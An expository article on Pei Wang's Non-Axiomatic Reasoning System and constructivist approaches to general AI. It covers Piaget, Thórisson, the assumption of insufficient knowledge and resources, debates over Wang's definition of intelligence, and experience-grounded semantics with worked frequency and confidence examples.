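# NARS and Experience-Grounded Cognitive Architectures for General AI

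## General AI, cognitive architectures and learning from experience

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine able to handle many kinds of problems, including kinds its designers did not foresee. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The Icelandic researcher Kristinn Thórisson, in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), imagined a machine that can learn to fix cars, do the dishes and cook dinner.

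Some designs for general AI start with very little knowledge and learn the rest from experience, with limited time and memory. The best developed is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on for more than thirty years. In 2026, large neural networks lead AI, far ahead of systems of this kind.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets these numbers by changing them gradually until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Language models, which today's chatbots and software agents run on, are neural networks trained this way to predict text. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts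 itself to collect more reward in future.

NARS draws on the older tradition of reasoning systems, which are programs that store knowledge as sentences in a formal language and use rules to derive new sentences. Classic reasoning systems prove theorems from axioms, which nothing learned later can overturn, using rules that guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. As Wang points out in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025), the logic behind these systems also ignores how many resources a proof requires, as long as the amount is finite.

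NARS is also a cognitive architecture, a design for memory, reasoning, learning and action that is meant to support many tasks and stays fixed while the contents of memory change. Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, puts the number of known architectures at more than 300. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, describe the cycle of Soar, one of the best known. When Soar cannot choose its next step, it sets up a smaller problem about that choice, solves it, returns the result, and compiles the solution into a new rule. When the same difficulty recurs, the rule fires and Soar skips the search.

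### Piaget and the construction of knowledge

Constructivism is the view that a learner has to build knowledge and cannot simply take it in. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) developed a constructivist account of how children learn, starting from action. "To know an object is to act on it," he wrote in *Development and Learning* (1964).

In Piaget's account, a newborn has a handful of reflexes, such as sucking and grasping. These are the first schemata (schemas, in most later writing), which are repeatable patterns of action that the child applies to new things. Applying an old schema to a new thing is called assimilation, as when a baby sucks on a blanket. Accommodation is changing a schema, or forming a new one, when the thing does not fit. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1955), Piaget describes the two as opposed at first, with assimilation preserving existing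 schemas and accommodation changing them. But neither works alone; a child with no schemas, for instance, would have nothing to adjust.

A child has to build even the notion of an object. At first, the infant's world consists of shifting images centred on its own activity. Piaget describes a baby who cannot turn a feeding bottle the right way round because it does not know that the bottle has another side. By about the age of two, the child lives among permanent objects that act on one another in space and time, and counts itself as one of them. In Piaget's phrase, intelligence "organises the world by organising itself". This work continues after two. Piaget cites experiments by André Rey in which children between three and eight repeated the same early errors when they faced an unfamiliar practical problem. Some expected a stick to draw an object along just because the two were touching.

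In 1950, Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, surveys the researchers who took up the idea, including Gary Drescher, whose program built schemas, each made of a context, an action and a result. Their constructivist approach opposes nativism, the view that evolution has wired in specialised machinery for most mental work. Constructivists give a program a little innate knowledge and some general-purpose ways of learning, and expect it to learn a great deal with them.

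*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Piaget's constructivism describes learners as building knowledge but doesn't specify the operators that build it, the constraints on those operators, or the structure the result must have. Psychologists can perhaps work without these details, but programmers need them to implement the theory. The inference rules in NARS are one proposal for the missing operators. The paper also warns that a system may accumulate representations that new knowledge then disrupts. Specifying the inference rules does not by itself solve that problem.

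### Hand-built systems and systems that grow

Thórisson argued that in nearly all AI up to 2009, people designed the modules, wrote them by hand and connected them. He called this approach constructionist AI. As an alternative, he proposed systems that generate much of their own code and manage their own growth, and he borrowed the word "constructivist" to name this approach constructivist AI.

He had built many hand-built systems of this kind. One enabled Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO to play board games with children. It combined vision, speech and gesture through a large set of hand-crafted modules, which ranged from a few dozen lines to tens of thousands. Another was an artificial radio host that learned, during a live conversation, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. A hand-built system can therefore learn, but the radio host learned only what its learning modules were designed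 to learn. Its modules could not change their own inputs and outputs beyond what the programmer had allowed, so the system as a whole could not reorganise itself for a different job.

Thórisson thought this would stop the approach well short of general AI. Attention, learning and analogy affect every part of a mind, so an engineer cannot add them as a separate module, and fixed connections between modules leave no other way to add them. Hand-crafted systems also tend to break on inputs their designers did not anticipate. Better tools help somewhat, but after a decade of using his own construction method, Thórisson judged its improvement over standard methods to be "at best linear", while general intelligence would need vastly larger and more complex systems than anyone had built.

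Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a system that grows from a seed, a minimal initial set of instructions general enough to get it started in any of the environments and tasks it is for. They state that no system can build itself completely from scratch, and they prevent the system from rewriting some of its parts, such as the management of its motivations. The approach draws only loosely on Piaget. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Thórisson described the association as a nod in Piaget's direction and said that his emphasis was on methodology.

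The case rests largely on one group's experience with a few large systems, and Thórisson anticipated the objection that two examples might not be representative. Later developments have supported about half of it. Systems that learn have overtaken hand-written ones, but the learning came from ever larger neural networks rather than self-organising architectures, and in 2009 he had described progress in machine learning as slow. He would probably not count those networks as a success for constructivism, since in the 2014 interview he classed every existing approach, including "sub-symbolic" ones, as constructionist. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) still recommend a constructivist stance as a starting point for general intelligence.

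Suppose a household robot encounters an air fryer, which its builders never planned for. If the robot is an assembly of hand-written modules, its vision module has no label for the air fryer and its planner has no steps for using it, so the robot is stuck until an engineer adds both. A constructivist robot would start from what it already knew about handles and drawers. It pulls the handle and the basket slides out as a drawer would, so up to this point the robot is relying on assimilation. When it pushes the basket back, a fan starts. Drawers don't do this, so the robot needs a new schema, or at least an exception to the old one. It can use what it learns on its second attempt, without being taken back to the lab.

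Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a neural network that controls robots. The company tested it on an air fryer without having collected any demonstrations of the task. When told simply to load a sweet potato, the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used such coaching sessions to train a higher-level component that produces the step-by-step instructions, and the robot could work through the task without a coach. A long search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the uncoached attempt as a failure. Physical Intelligence released newer models in October 2026.

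This robot fits neither half of Thórisson's contrast very well. Nobody wrote an air-fryer module for it, but it did not retain the lesson by itself either. The lasting improvement came from another round of training that the company ran. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, sees this separation of training from work as typical of machine learning, where a learning algorithm first produces a model and the model then does its job. He observes that people usually learn while they work.

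### NARS and the claim that reasoning and learning are one process

NARS has no separate training phase. Wang set out the design in his doctoral thesis at Indiana University, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), though almost all the ideas were already in the master's thesis he finished in Beijing in 1986. The doctoral thesis defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt under insufficient knowledge and resources. The system is called non-axiomatic because its knowledge is always insufficient, so new evidence may overturn any of its beliefs, including what its users told it on the first day. It is still a reasoning system because it applies rules of inference to sentences.

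NARS has three parts: a language, a logic and a control mechanism. The basic sentence of the language, Narsese, is the inheritance statement S → P, which roughly means "S is a kind of P", as in robin → bird. The rules of the logic, Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), typically derive a new sentence from two existing ones and attach numbers that show how far the evidence supports it. The control mechanism manages memory and chooses which sentences to combine, since there is never time to try every combination. Together, the parts form a single process that Wang intends to handle reasoning, learning, planning and perceiving, which most AI research assigns to separate mechanisms.

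NARS treats every input as a task, which can be a judgment to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. It then repeats a short cycle until someone stops the program. It selects a concept, the unit of memory that stores the system's tasks and beliefs about one term, and then selects a task and a belief within that concept. Items with higher priority are more likely to be selected each time. The inference rules derive new tasks from the pair, and some of these enter memory and compete with everything already there. NARS has no algorithm for any particular class of problem. Its sequence of steps depends on what it selects as it runs, so it may process the same problem differently a second time and give a different answer.

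NARS is constructivist in some parts but not in others. Wang wrote its rules and control mechanism by hand, and they don't change. Its beliefs, concepts and priorities come from experience or change with it. Thórisson put "reasoning systems" on his constructionist list, but NARS as a whole fits the ordinary meaning of "constructivist", a system that builds most of its own knowledge and skills from a small start.

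A small example from Wang shows what he means by treating reasoning and learning as one process. NARS has two beliefs, that Tweety is a robin and that Tweety is yellow. Each has a frequency of 1.0, meaning all the evidence so far is positive, and a confidence of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises with the amount of evidence. The induction rule combines them into "robins are yellow", with a frequency of 1.0 but a confidence of only 0.45. This step is reasoning because it draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is also learning because it adds to memory a general belief about robins, based on one bird.

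The system plans by running the same cycle on a goal. If the goal is an open door and the system believes that pressing a certain button opens it, the rules derive the goal of pressing the button. In perception, the rules combine simple terms into compound terms that summarise incoming experience. The system keeps the compounds that prove useful and eventually forgets the rest.

Other designers have combined reasoning and learning in different ways. Hybrid systems, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson, join existing techniques for a particular application. Wang questions whether their parts can cooperate in situations nobody anticipated. Integrated systems have a reasoning module and a learning module that their designers planned together. Wang puts Soar in this group because it has rules for routine work and a separate mechanism for adding new ones. He is more sceptical about joining symbolic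 reasoning to neural networks. He argues that we can describe the brain at the level of concepts or the level of neurons, but that it does not consist of a conceptual part and a neural part. Like NARS, some other designs are unified. A Bayesian network uses one theorem of probability for both reasoning and learning, and some deep-learning researchers treat reasoning as another mapping from inputs to outputs for a network to learn.

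The Tweety example is enough to establish that NARS runs on a single process, but it is harder to determine how well that process does four jobs. Wang acknowledges this difficulty when he says that the challenge for a unified approach is to provide the functions at all. Most builders of language-model agents have instead put a model at the center and added memory, planning and error recovery around it. Fan and Lan examined forty-two recent systems and mechanisms and found that these additions now do much of what the old cognitive architectures did, often without any documented borrowing from them. They found that most of what was still missing was connections between the additions, for instance between an agent's uncertainty and its decision to stop or use more computation. NARS, which uses one process instead of separate components, is not among the ten historical architectures in their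 comparison.

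## The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang derives the design of NARS from the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). Under this assumption, an intelligent system has to be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks of any content. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) treats this as normal for anything intelligent, including people and animals.

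### What each condition rules out

A finite system has a roughly constant speed and a roughly constant amount of memory. Every real machine is finite, but many theoretical models ignore this condition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter deliberately leave resource limits out of their measure of intelligence. To meet the condition, a system has to manage its own time and memory. A household robot that stores everything its cameras record will eventually run out of space, so it needs some way to decide what to delete. A design fails this condition if it keeps every fact forever or relies on an engineer to add memory whenever it runs short.

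Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, including while the system is busy. Every task also has a time limit, even if it is only "as soon as possible", and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. This rules out a program that must finish processing one input before it accepts the next. A robot that is planning dinner when a pan catches fire has to put the plan aside. Engineers usually reserve "real-time" for systems that guarantee a response by a deadline. Wang uses it more loosely, since NARS offers no guarantees and gives the best answer it has found so far.

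Openness concerns the content of the system's experience. In *A New Approach Toward AI*, a chapter of his 2006 book *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang puts no constraint on what the system may experience, as long as its interface language can represent it. People may tell the system anything, or ask it to do anything, in a form it accepts, though a robot without a microphone can't take spoken orders. The system therefore has to cope with tasks it has no skill for and information that contradicts its beliefs.

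This assumption rules out a fixed set of problem types and a store of knowledge that works only while its contents are consistent. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If one user tells a theorem prover that the back door is locked and another tells it that the door is not locked, the program can then prove that the house has no doors.

Many ordinary systems meet some of these conditions. An aircraft's autopilot is finite and works in real time, but it has a fixed set of jobs. Wang defends the full combination as realistic. He points out in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that hardware can hold only so much data at once, and that a system doesn't fully control its environment or when new goals will arrive.

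### Why a solved problem does not make knowledge sufficient

Here, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. Conventional programming depends on both. The programmer defines the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm that computes it, and runs the algorithm on a machine that is fast enough.

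This can fail at any step. "Cook something nice" does not define a mapping. Even when a problem is well defined, the system may have no algorithm for it. An algorithm for chess could examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish running it.

An obvious objection is that if the system solves a problem, it must have had enough knowledge and time to solve it. Wang replies that knowledge and resources are insufficient when the system starts on the task, and that AIKR describes how the system works in general rather than how it does on one task. In his 2025 introduction to NARS, he goes further and says that the system's knowledge is still insufficient after it solves the problem, because more evidence or time might change its answer.

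Suppose someone asks the robot to fetch the rice. It has found the rice on the top shelf five times, so it looks there and finds it again. It still has no procedure that is certain to work, since anyone might move the rice tonight. By contrast, a standard algorithm puts ten numbers in order correctly every time, and nothing the system learns later will change the result. Wang accepts that an intelligent system also meets tasks of this sort, but he says it doesn't really need intelligence for them.

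His argument fits questions about the world better than it fits mathematics. Once someone has correctly proved that there are infinitely many primes, further evidence will not reverse the conclusion, though a proof that looked correct may turn out to contain a mistake. NARS would keep even this conclusion open to revision, which is safe but doesn't reflect the difference between mathematical and empirical knowledge.

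### Axiomatic, semi-axiomatic and non-axiomatic systems

Wang sorts reasoning systems into three classes by how far they assume that knowledge and resources are sufficient. A pure-axiomatic system assumes throughout that both are sufficient. Euclid's geometry is the classic example, since the axioms contain everything the theorems need. Wang's Inheritance Logic, which he built as a step towards NARS, also belongs to this class. He uses it to define how the language and rules should behave in the ideal case before he extends them to incomplete evidence.

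A semi-axiomatic system allows for insufficient knowledge and resources in only some respects, and Wang puts much of AI in this category. One example is non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Given the rule that birds normally fly, a program concludes that Tweety the bird flies, then withdraws the conclusion when it is told that Tweety is a penguin. But it doesn't revise the rule itself, however many flightless birds it is told about.

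Wang has a similar complaint about Bayesian methods, which use Bayes' theorem to update probabilities as evidence arrives. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, an annotated list of his publications, says that Bayesianism has no general rule for revising beliefs. Wang's point is that the theorem, which a Bayesian would call such a rule, updates probabilities within a set of starting assumptions without changing those assumptions.

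A non-axiomatic system assumes that its knowledge and resources are insufficient in every respect, and NARS is Wang's example. Only its beliefs are non-axiomatic, and a critic could call its fixed inference rules axioms. If they are, every program is at least partly axiomatic, and it is more useful to compare systems by how much of what they rely on can change while they run, a comparison in which NARS does well.

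### Adaptation and relative rationality

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt under AIKR, and he applies the definition only to information-processing systems. He defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and allocating limited resources among unlimited demands. Adaptation happens within the lifetime of a single system, and the term refers to the attempt rather than the result. Suppose a delivery has come at nine every weekday for a month, so a robot starts waiting at the door at nine. On a public holiday, no delivery comes. The robot's change of habit was still adaptive in Wang's sense, because he judges the change by the experience that led to it.

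The opposite of intelligence, on this definition, is an ability that never changes. In animals we usually call this instinct, and in computers Wang calls it computation. He thinks intelligence has the advantage in environments that change, but not too fast or too radically. Where little changes, an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient, and in complete chaos no system works.

This assumption leads to a standard of relative rationality, under which a conclusion is rational if it is the best one the system could reach with the evidence and time it had, even if it turns out to be false. Suppose two robots must say whether the corner shop is open. One has found it open on each of the last forty afternoons and says yes. The other has never been there and says no. The shop is shut today because the owner is ill. The first robot's answer was wrong but more rational, because it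 was based on the evidence the robot had.

Wang needs a standard like this because no system could meet a stricter one under AIKR. The future may differ from the past, so no amount of evidence guarantees a prediction. Time is limited, so the system has to skip possibilities it knows to be relevant, even though one of them might have led to a better answer. He applies the same reasoning to people. NARS reproduces several well-known human biases, which Wang regards as inevitable results of adapting under AIKR. In his view, psychologists count these biases as errors because they judge human reasoning by classical logic and probability theory, which ignore limits on knowledge and time.

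Relative rationality risks excusing any failure, but it can still identify bad reasoning. If the first robot had time to consult all forty visits and looked at only three, it reasoned badly by Wang's own standard. But this judgment requires knowing what the robot could have done in the time, which depends on how it divides its time and memory. With a poor control mechanism, poor conclusions would be the best available. Relative rationality can therefore assess an answer given the mechanism, but the mechanism needs a separate test.

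### The debate over Wang's definition

The 2019 article appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which published commentaries on it and Wang's response in 2020. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Wang requires a good definition to be close to common usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. He then sorts existing definitions by what they take from people: the structure of the brain, behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, separate functions such as learning and planning, or, as in his own definition, a general principle.

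Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition of intelligence "the most important one proposed to date". He has written several papers with Wang and co-edited the commentaries, so he is not a neutral judge. Even so, he finds the word "adaptation" too loose, because sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by evolution, yet neither is intelligent. He would also require the adaptation to be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or somebody else can impose arbitrary conditions on it, such as doing the dishes without breaking them, or before noon.

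Wang's text already excludes these cases. Sand does not process information. He explicitly excludes evolution because the changes in a species arise independently of experience and are selected afterwards. A self-tuning thermostat is a harder case, but he says in *A New Approach Toward AI* that adjusting a few parameters is not enough for intelligence, and a thermostat is not open to new tasks. Thórisson's addition is still useful because it includes goals, which Wang's one-sentence definition doesn't mention.

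These exclusions, though, come almost entirely from the explanation rather than the definition itself. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this complaint in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020). He counts two and a half pages of prose that a reader needs to understand the one-sentence definition, and concludes that it fails Wang's own requirement of exactness. For example, a spam filter that keeps learning from its user is finite, handles messages as they arrive, and may receive messages that say anything. Only the surrounding prose makes clear that it doesn't meet the definition, because nobody can give it a task other than sorting mail.

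In its defence, the article argues that exactness comes in degrees, that a definition with empirical content can't be completely formal, and that choosing between definitions always means compromising among the four requirements. This is reasonable, but it concedes Stone's point. Stone also prefers a "big tent" in which many definitions coexist. Wang agrees that no single definition is the correct one, but he thinks the projects built on different definitions are separate fields that share a name for historical reasons. Stone and Wang disagree more about whether sharing the name does harm than about the facts.

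Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, object that Wang gives too little weight to success. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that his definition might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly with shortage, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed.

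The composer is the weaker counterexample. No known procedure is certain to produce a great symphony, so composing one is itself work under insufficient knowledge, and Wang doesn't require anyone to adapt equally well to everything. The expert is a stronger counterexample. On Wang's terms, the inborn part of a bee's navigation is instinct, and whatever an expert has learned is skill, so an expert that could no longer learn would have skill without intelligence. That is consistent, but most people would still call such an expert intelligent, so the definition doesn't fully meet the requirement of staying close to common usage.

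Crosby and Shevlin also note that progress towards intelligence is hard to measure, which is why researchers turn to tasks with clear criteria of success. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) offers a way to measure it. The paper defines a system's skill, S(t), as its score for solving problems at time t, and identifies intelligence with the rate at which skill grows, S′(t). For an ordinary program the rate is zero. In machine learning as Wang describes it, the rate is positive during training and then falls towards zero, while for NARS it should stay roughly constant.

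Suppose one program scores 90 out of 100 from the start and never changes, while another starts at 10 and gains five points a week. After eight weeks the second scores only 50, but by this measure it is more intelligent. The distinction between skill and intelligence matters for claims that general AI has already arrived, such as the one in the 2026 *Nature* commentary discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, because a list of what a system can do is evidence of skill.

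The proposal answers the charge that the definition can't be measured at all, but it leaves many questions unresolved. After eighteen weeks, the second program reaches 100 and its rate drops to zero, though the program itself has not changed. The testers have to keep finding new tasks, and their choice of tasks affects the rate. Wang accepts that every selection of problems introduces some bias, that no single test can settle the matter, and that even different versions of NARS may have no complete ranking. The constant rate for NARS is also expected from its design rather than measured.

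Wang holds that systems built on very different ideas of intelligence can be compared only for skill in a particular application, not for intelligence. NARS therefore doesn't have to be measured against language models on intelligence, but Wang also loses one of the more convincing ways to show that his definition is fruitful.

### Heuristics and Herbert Simon's bounded rationality

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, questions Wang's distinction between intelligence and computation. Wang describes a conventional program as following a predetermined correct procedure. Rapaport replies that AI programs have relied on heuristics from the beginning. He defines a heuristic as an algorithm that solves a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one, so a program can follow an exact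 procedure without producing a perfect answer.

Wang grants that a computer ultimately runs on algorithms. He distinguishes NARS by its case-by-case handling of problems, which does differ from how a sorting program works. But any program that updates its memory can treat the same question differently the second time, and Rapaport asks who ever said that a single algorithm had to do everything. Wang's contrast describes a style of design well, but it doesn't show that intelligence goes beyond computation.

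Rapaport also discusses an old problem with definitions of AI. If AI means whatever computers can't yet do, each success removes something from the field. Wang raises this objection to definitions based on hard problems. Rapaport quotes a remark by Daniel Schlegel that Wang's definition would have the same problem if it did not contain the word "capacity". Without that word, an action would stop counting as intelligent once the system had mastered it and no longer needed to adapt. Because the definition refers to a capacity, the system stays intelligent as long as it could still adapt, even when nothing requires it to.

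Rapaport thinks Wang should be sympathetic to heuristics because heuristics are close to bounded rationality, an idea from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon held that people have limited information, time and powers of calculation, so they take the first good enough option they find instead of comparing every option to choose the best. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence, and his concept of relative rationality likewise doesn't measure people against an ideal reasoner with no limits.

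For Wang, however, "insufficient" is a stronger condition than "bounded". Limited resources may still be enough for some problems, so a system can cope with its limits by accepting only the tasks it can handle. A chess program, for example, has to move before its clock runs out, but it never has to handle a request outside chess, such as booking a taxi. Under AIKR, a system can't restrict its tasks in this way. As Wang sees it, bounded rationality covers roughly the finite condition. It assumes limited time and incomplete information, but it doesn't require new tasks to interrupt old ones or to be new in kind.

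He makes the same criticism of Simon's programs, including the General Problem Solver and Bacon, a program for scientific discovery. They searched selectively, but they did not work in real time or learn or revise the heuristics that guided the search. The criticism fits the programs better than it fits Simon's theory of human choice, which already includes a simple form of adaptation. In that theory, the standard for "good enough" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

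Stuart Russell later defined the idea more formally as bounded optimality, which aims for the most successful behaviour that the available information and computing power allow. Wang objects that this still treats the problem as choosing one program from a given set. NARS has to assemble its programs from existing parts while it works, without knowing how much time it will have.

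## How experience gives terms their meaning and beliefs their degree of truth

NARS has to accept input of any content, so later evidence may contradict any of its beliefs. This makes it hard to say when a belief counts as true or what its words mean. A semantics is a theory of meaning and truth for a language. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) says that a semantics serves two purposes in a reasoning system: it shows outsiders how to translate the system's sentences, and it justifies the inference rules.

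### Reference and experience

The usual way to define meaning and truth in a formal language is model-theoretic semantics, which the logician Alfred Tarski founded. It starts with a model, which uses a second language, such as English, to describe some objects and the facts about them. An interpretation then links each word of the formal language to something in the model. The word means whatever it is linked to, and a sentence is true if it matches a fact. If "flower" is linked to a particular flower and "pot" to a particular pot, then "the flower is in the pot" is true as long as that flower is in that pot.

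Model-theoretic semantics works well in mathematics, where a proof should hold for any objects that satisfy the axioms. Wang first tried it for NARS, but found it of little help. A model specifies what the terms mean to human readers, but the program never uses it. If new knowledge must also never change whether a statement is true, a system that is always open to new knowledge can never call anything true. And no rule for generalising from examples would count as valid, because such a rule can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

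Many AI researchers who disliked model-theoretic semantics gave up formal languages along with it and turned to neural networks or robots. Wang kept a formal language but adopted experience-grounded semantics, in which meaning and truth depend on the inputs the system has received. *A Show of Two Semantics* contrasts the two theories using the potted flower. On Wang's account, the meaning of "flower" lies in its relations with other words, such as "plant" and "blossom", and the truth value of the sentence shows how far the evidence supports it.

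### Extension and intension

The basic relation between terms in NARS is inheritance, as in robin → bird. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) defines it by two properties alone. It is reflexive, so X → X holds for every term X, and transitive, so if X → Y and Y → Z hold, X → Z holds too.

The meaning of a term T consists of its extension and its intension. The extension contains every term x in the system's experience for which x → T holds, and these are the known special cases of T. The intension contains every x for which T → x holds, and these are its known generalisations. Logicians traditionally use "extension" for a set of things in the world and "intension" for an idea or description, but here both are sets of terms.

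Suppose a new system receives four sentences: robin → bird, swan → bird, swan → swimmer and swimmer → animal. For now, each is simply true. The system also derives swan → animal by transitivity. The table shows what the five terms then mean to the system, omitting that every term belongs to its own extension and intension. The last column shows the effect of one more input, bird → animal.

| Term | Extension | Intension | Change after bird → animal |
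|---|---|---|---|
| robin | none | bird | intension gains animal |
| swan | none | bird, swimmer, animal | none |
| bird | robin, swan | none | intension gains animal |
| swimmer | swan | animal | none |
| animal | swimmer, swan | none | extension gains bird and robin |

The new sentence changes the meaning of "robin" without mentioning robins, because the system can now derive that a robin is an animal. "Swan" keeps its meaning because the system had already connected swans with animals through swimming. These meanings are very limited, since the system has no information about how a robin looks or sounds. Before the system received its first sentence about robins, the word had no meaning to it.

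A theorem connects meaning and truth. S → P holds exactly when the extension of S lies within the extension of P, or equivalently, when the intension of P lies within the intension of S. After the new input, for example, everything in the extension of "bird" is also in the extension of "animal". Inheritance is therefore perfect when the overlap is complete, and Wang uses partial overlap to define degrees of truth.

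In a running system, meaning also varies with context. NARS doesn't have time to consider all its beliefs about a term, so it uses the relations that currently have high priority. When asked whether a swan needs feeding, it may use swan → animal and ignore swan → swimmer. Compound terms also acquire their own meanings. "Night bus" first means a bus that runs at night. Once the system receives the information that night buses are crowded, this becomes part of the term's meaning, even though it doesn't follow from "night" or "bus".

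### Positive and negative evidence

A term M is positive evidence for S → P if it belongs to the extensions of both S and P, or to the intensions of both. It is negative evidence if it belongs to the extension of S but not of P, or to the intension of P but not of S.

For the statement "ravens are black things", a black raven is positive evidence and a white raven is negative evidence. Properties also count as evidence. For "penguins are birds", having feathers is positive evidence because it belongs to the intensions of both terms, while flying is negative evidence because birds generally fly and penguins don't. The amount of positive evidence, w+, is the number of positive items, and the total amount of evidence, w, is the number of positive and negative items together.

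These definitions come from an idealised logic in which any statement the system can't derive is false. Taken literally, they would make a raven of unreported colour evidence against the statement that ravens are black. In the working logic, a raven counts as negative evidence only if the system has a belief that the bird is not black. If the system has no belief about the raven's colour, the raven is not evidence either way.

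Wang also uses these definitions to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In standard predicate logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green shirt is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so it seems to confirm that ravens are black. In NARS, the two sentences have the same negative evidence, non-black ravens, but different positive evidence. The shirt supports the sentence about non-black things and doesn't directly affect the one about ravens. The drawback is that NARS can't treat the two sentences as interchangeable, the way a mathematician would.

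### Why a belief needs two numbers

The frequency of a statement is the positive share of its evidence:

f = w+ / w

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, explains why this number is not enough. A system that has seen one crow, a black one, and a system that has seen ten thousand, all black, both assign "crows are black" a frequency of 1. The system with one crow should be much readier to change its mind. Wang therefore adds confidence:

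c = w / (w + k)

Here k is the evidential horizon, a constant amount of future evidence. Confidence is the ratio of the evidence the system has now to the evidence it will have once k more units arrive. Wang limits the comparison to the near future because an open system may receive evidence forever, and any finite amount is negligible next to an infinite one. With k = 1, one item of evidence gives a confidence of 0.5, and nine items give 0.9. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

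Suppose a household robot has checked ten tomatoes from a market stall and found eight ripe. The statement "this stall's tomatoes are ripe" then has frequency f = 8/10 = 0.80 and confidence c = 10/11, or about 0.91. The next tomato will move the frequency to 8/11 (0.73) if it is unripe or 9/11 (0.82) if it is ripe. These two values are the ends of the frequency interval, which runs from w+/(w + k) to (w+ + k)/(w + k). Its width is always 1 − c, so the interval narrows as confidence grows.

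The system also needs a single number for choosing between options, and Wang calls it expectation:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

With no evidence, e is 1/2, which favours neither the statement nor its negation. As confidence rises, e moves from 1/2 towards the frequency. For the tomatoes, e is 0.91 × 0.30 + 0.50, or about 0.77, which is also the midpoint of the frequency interval.

A robot that has checked a thousand tomatoes and found 800 ripe has the same frequency but a very different belief:

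| | 8 of 10 | 800 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Frequency interval | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.799 to 0.800 |
| Expectation | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Frequency after ten more tomatoes, all unripe | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Ten bad tomatoes halve the frequency in the smaller sample and barely affect it in the larger one.

Expectation also lets the robot compare stalls. Suppose the only tomato it has tried from a second stall was ripe. That stall has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5, so its expectation is 0.75, and the robot goes back to the first stall. If k were 0.5, the expectations would be about 0.79 for the first stall and 0.83 for the second, and the robot would choose the second. Wang calls k a "personality parameter". A larger k makes a system more cautious, and he doesn't think any value is best for every system.

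Readers who know statistics may misread both confidence and the interval. A confidence of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the frequency is correct. Wang's interval shows where the frequency could lie after the next k units of evidence, and he does not assume that a true proportion exists. A statistician's confidence interval is meant to capture such a proportion. For eight successes in ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, far wider than Wang's 0.73 to 0.82. His interval covers only the next k units, and after ten more tomatoes the frequency could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. The statistician Peter Walley derived an interval of the same form within probability theory. Wang disagrees with Bayesians mainly about how to combine and revise beliefs.

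NARS seldom gets its numbers by counting. They usually come from a user or from inference, and Wang interprets them by using counts as a single scale for testimony, inference and observation. With k = 1, a belief with a confidence of 0.9 is as strong as one that rests on nine ideal observations, whether or not anybody made them. But NARS cannot independently check a number when it first arrives, so a rumour that a user enters with a confidence of 0.99 gets the weight of 99 observations.

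### Truth from the system's point of view

The ordinary distinction between a true statement and a strongly held belief largely disappears in this theory. Suppose everyone in the house tells the robot that the attic is empty, when it contains a piano. The robot's belief has high frequency and high confidence, which in NARS is a high truth value. Someone who has been in the attic would call the belief false. Wang accepts this description but points out that this person is also relying on experience and has more of it than the robot.

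Wang argues that a system can compare a belief with the world only through further experience, though he doesn't deny that the world exists independently of anyone's beliefs. He calls truth "subjective, but not arbitrary" because the evidence determines a belief's truth value, and systems that talk to one another come to share evidence.

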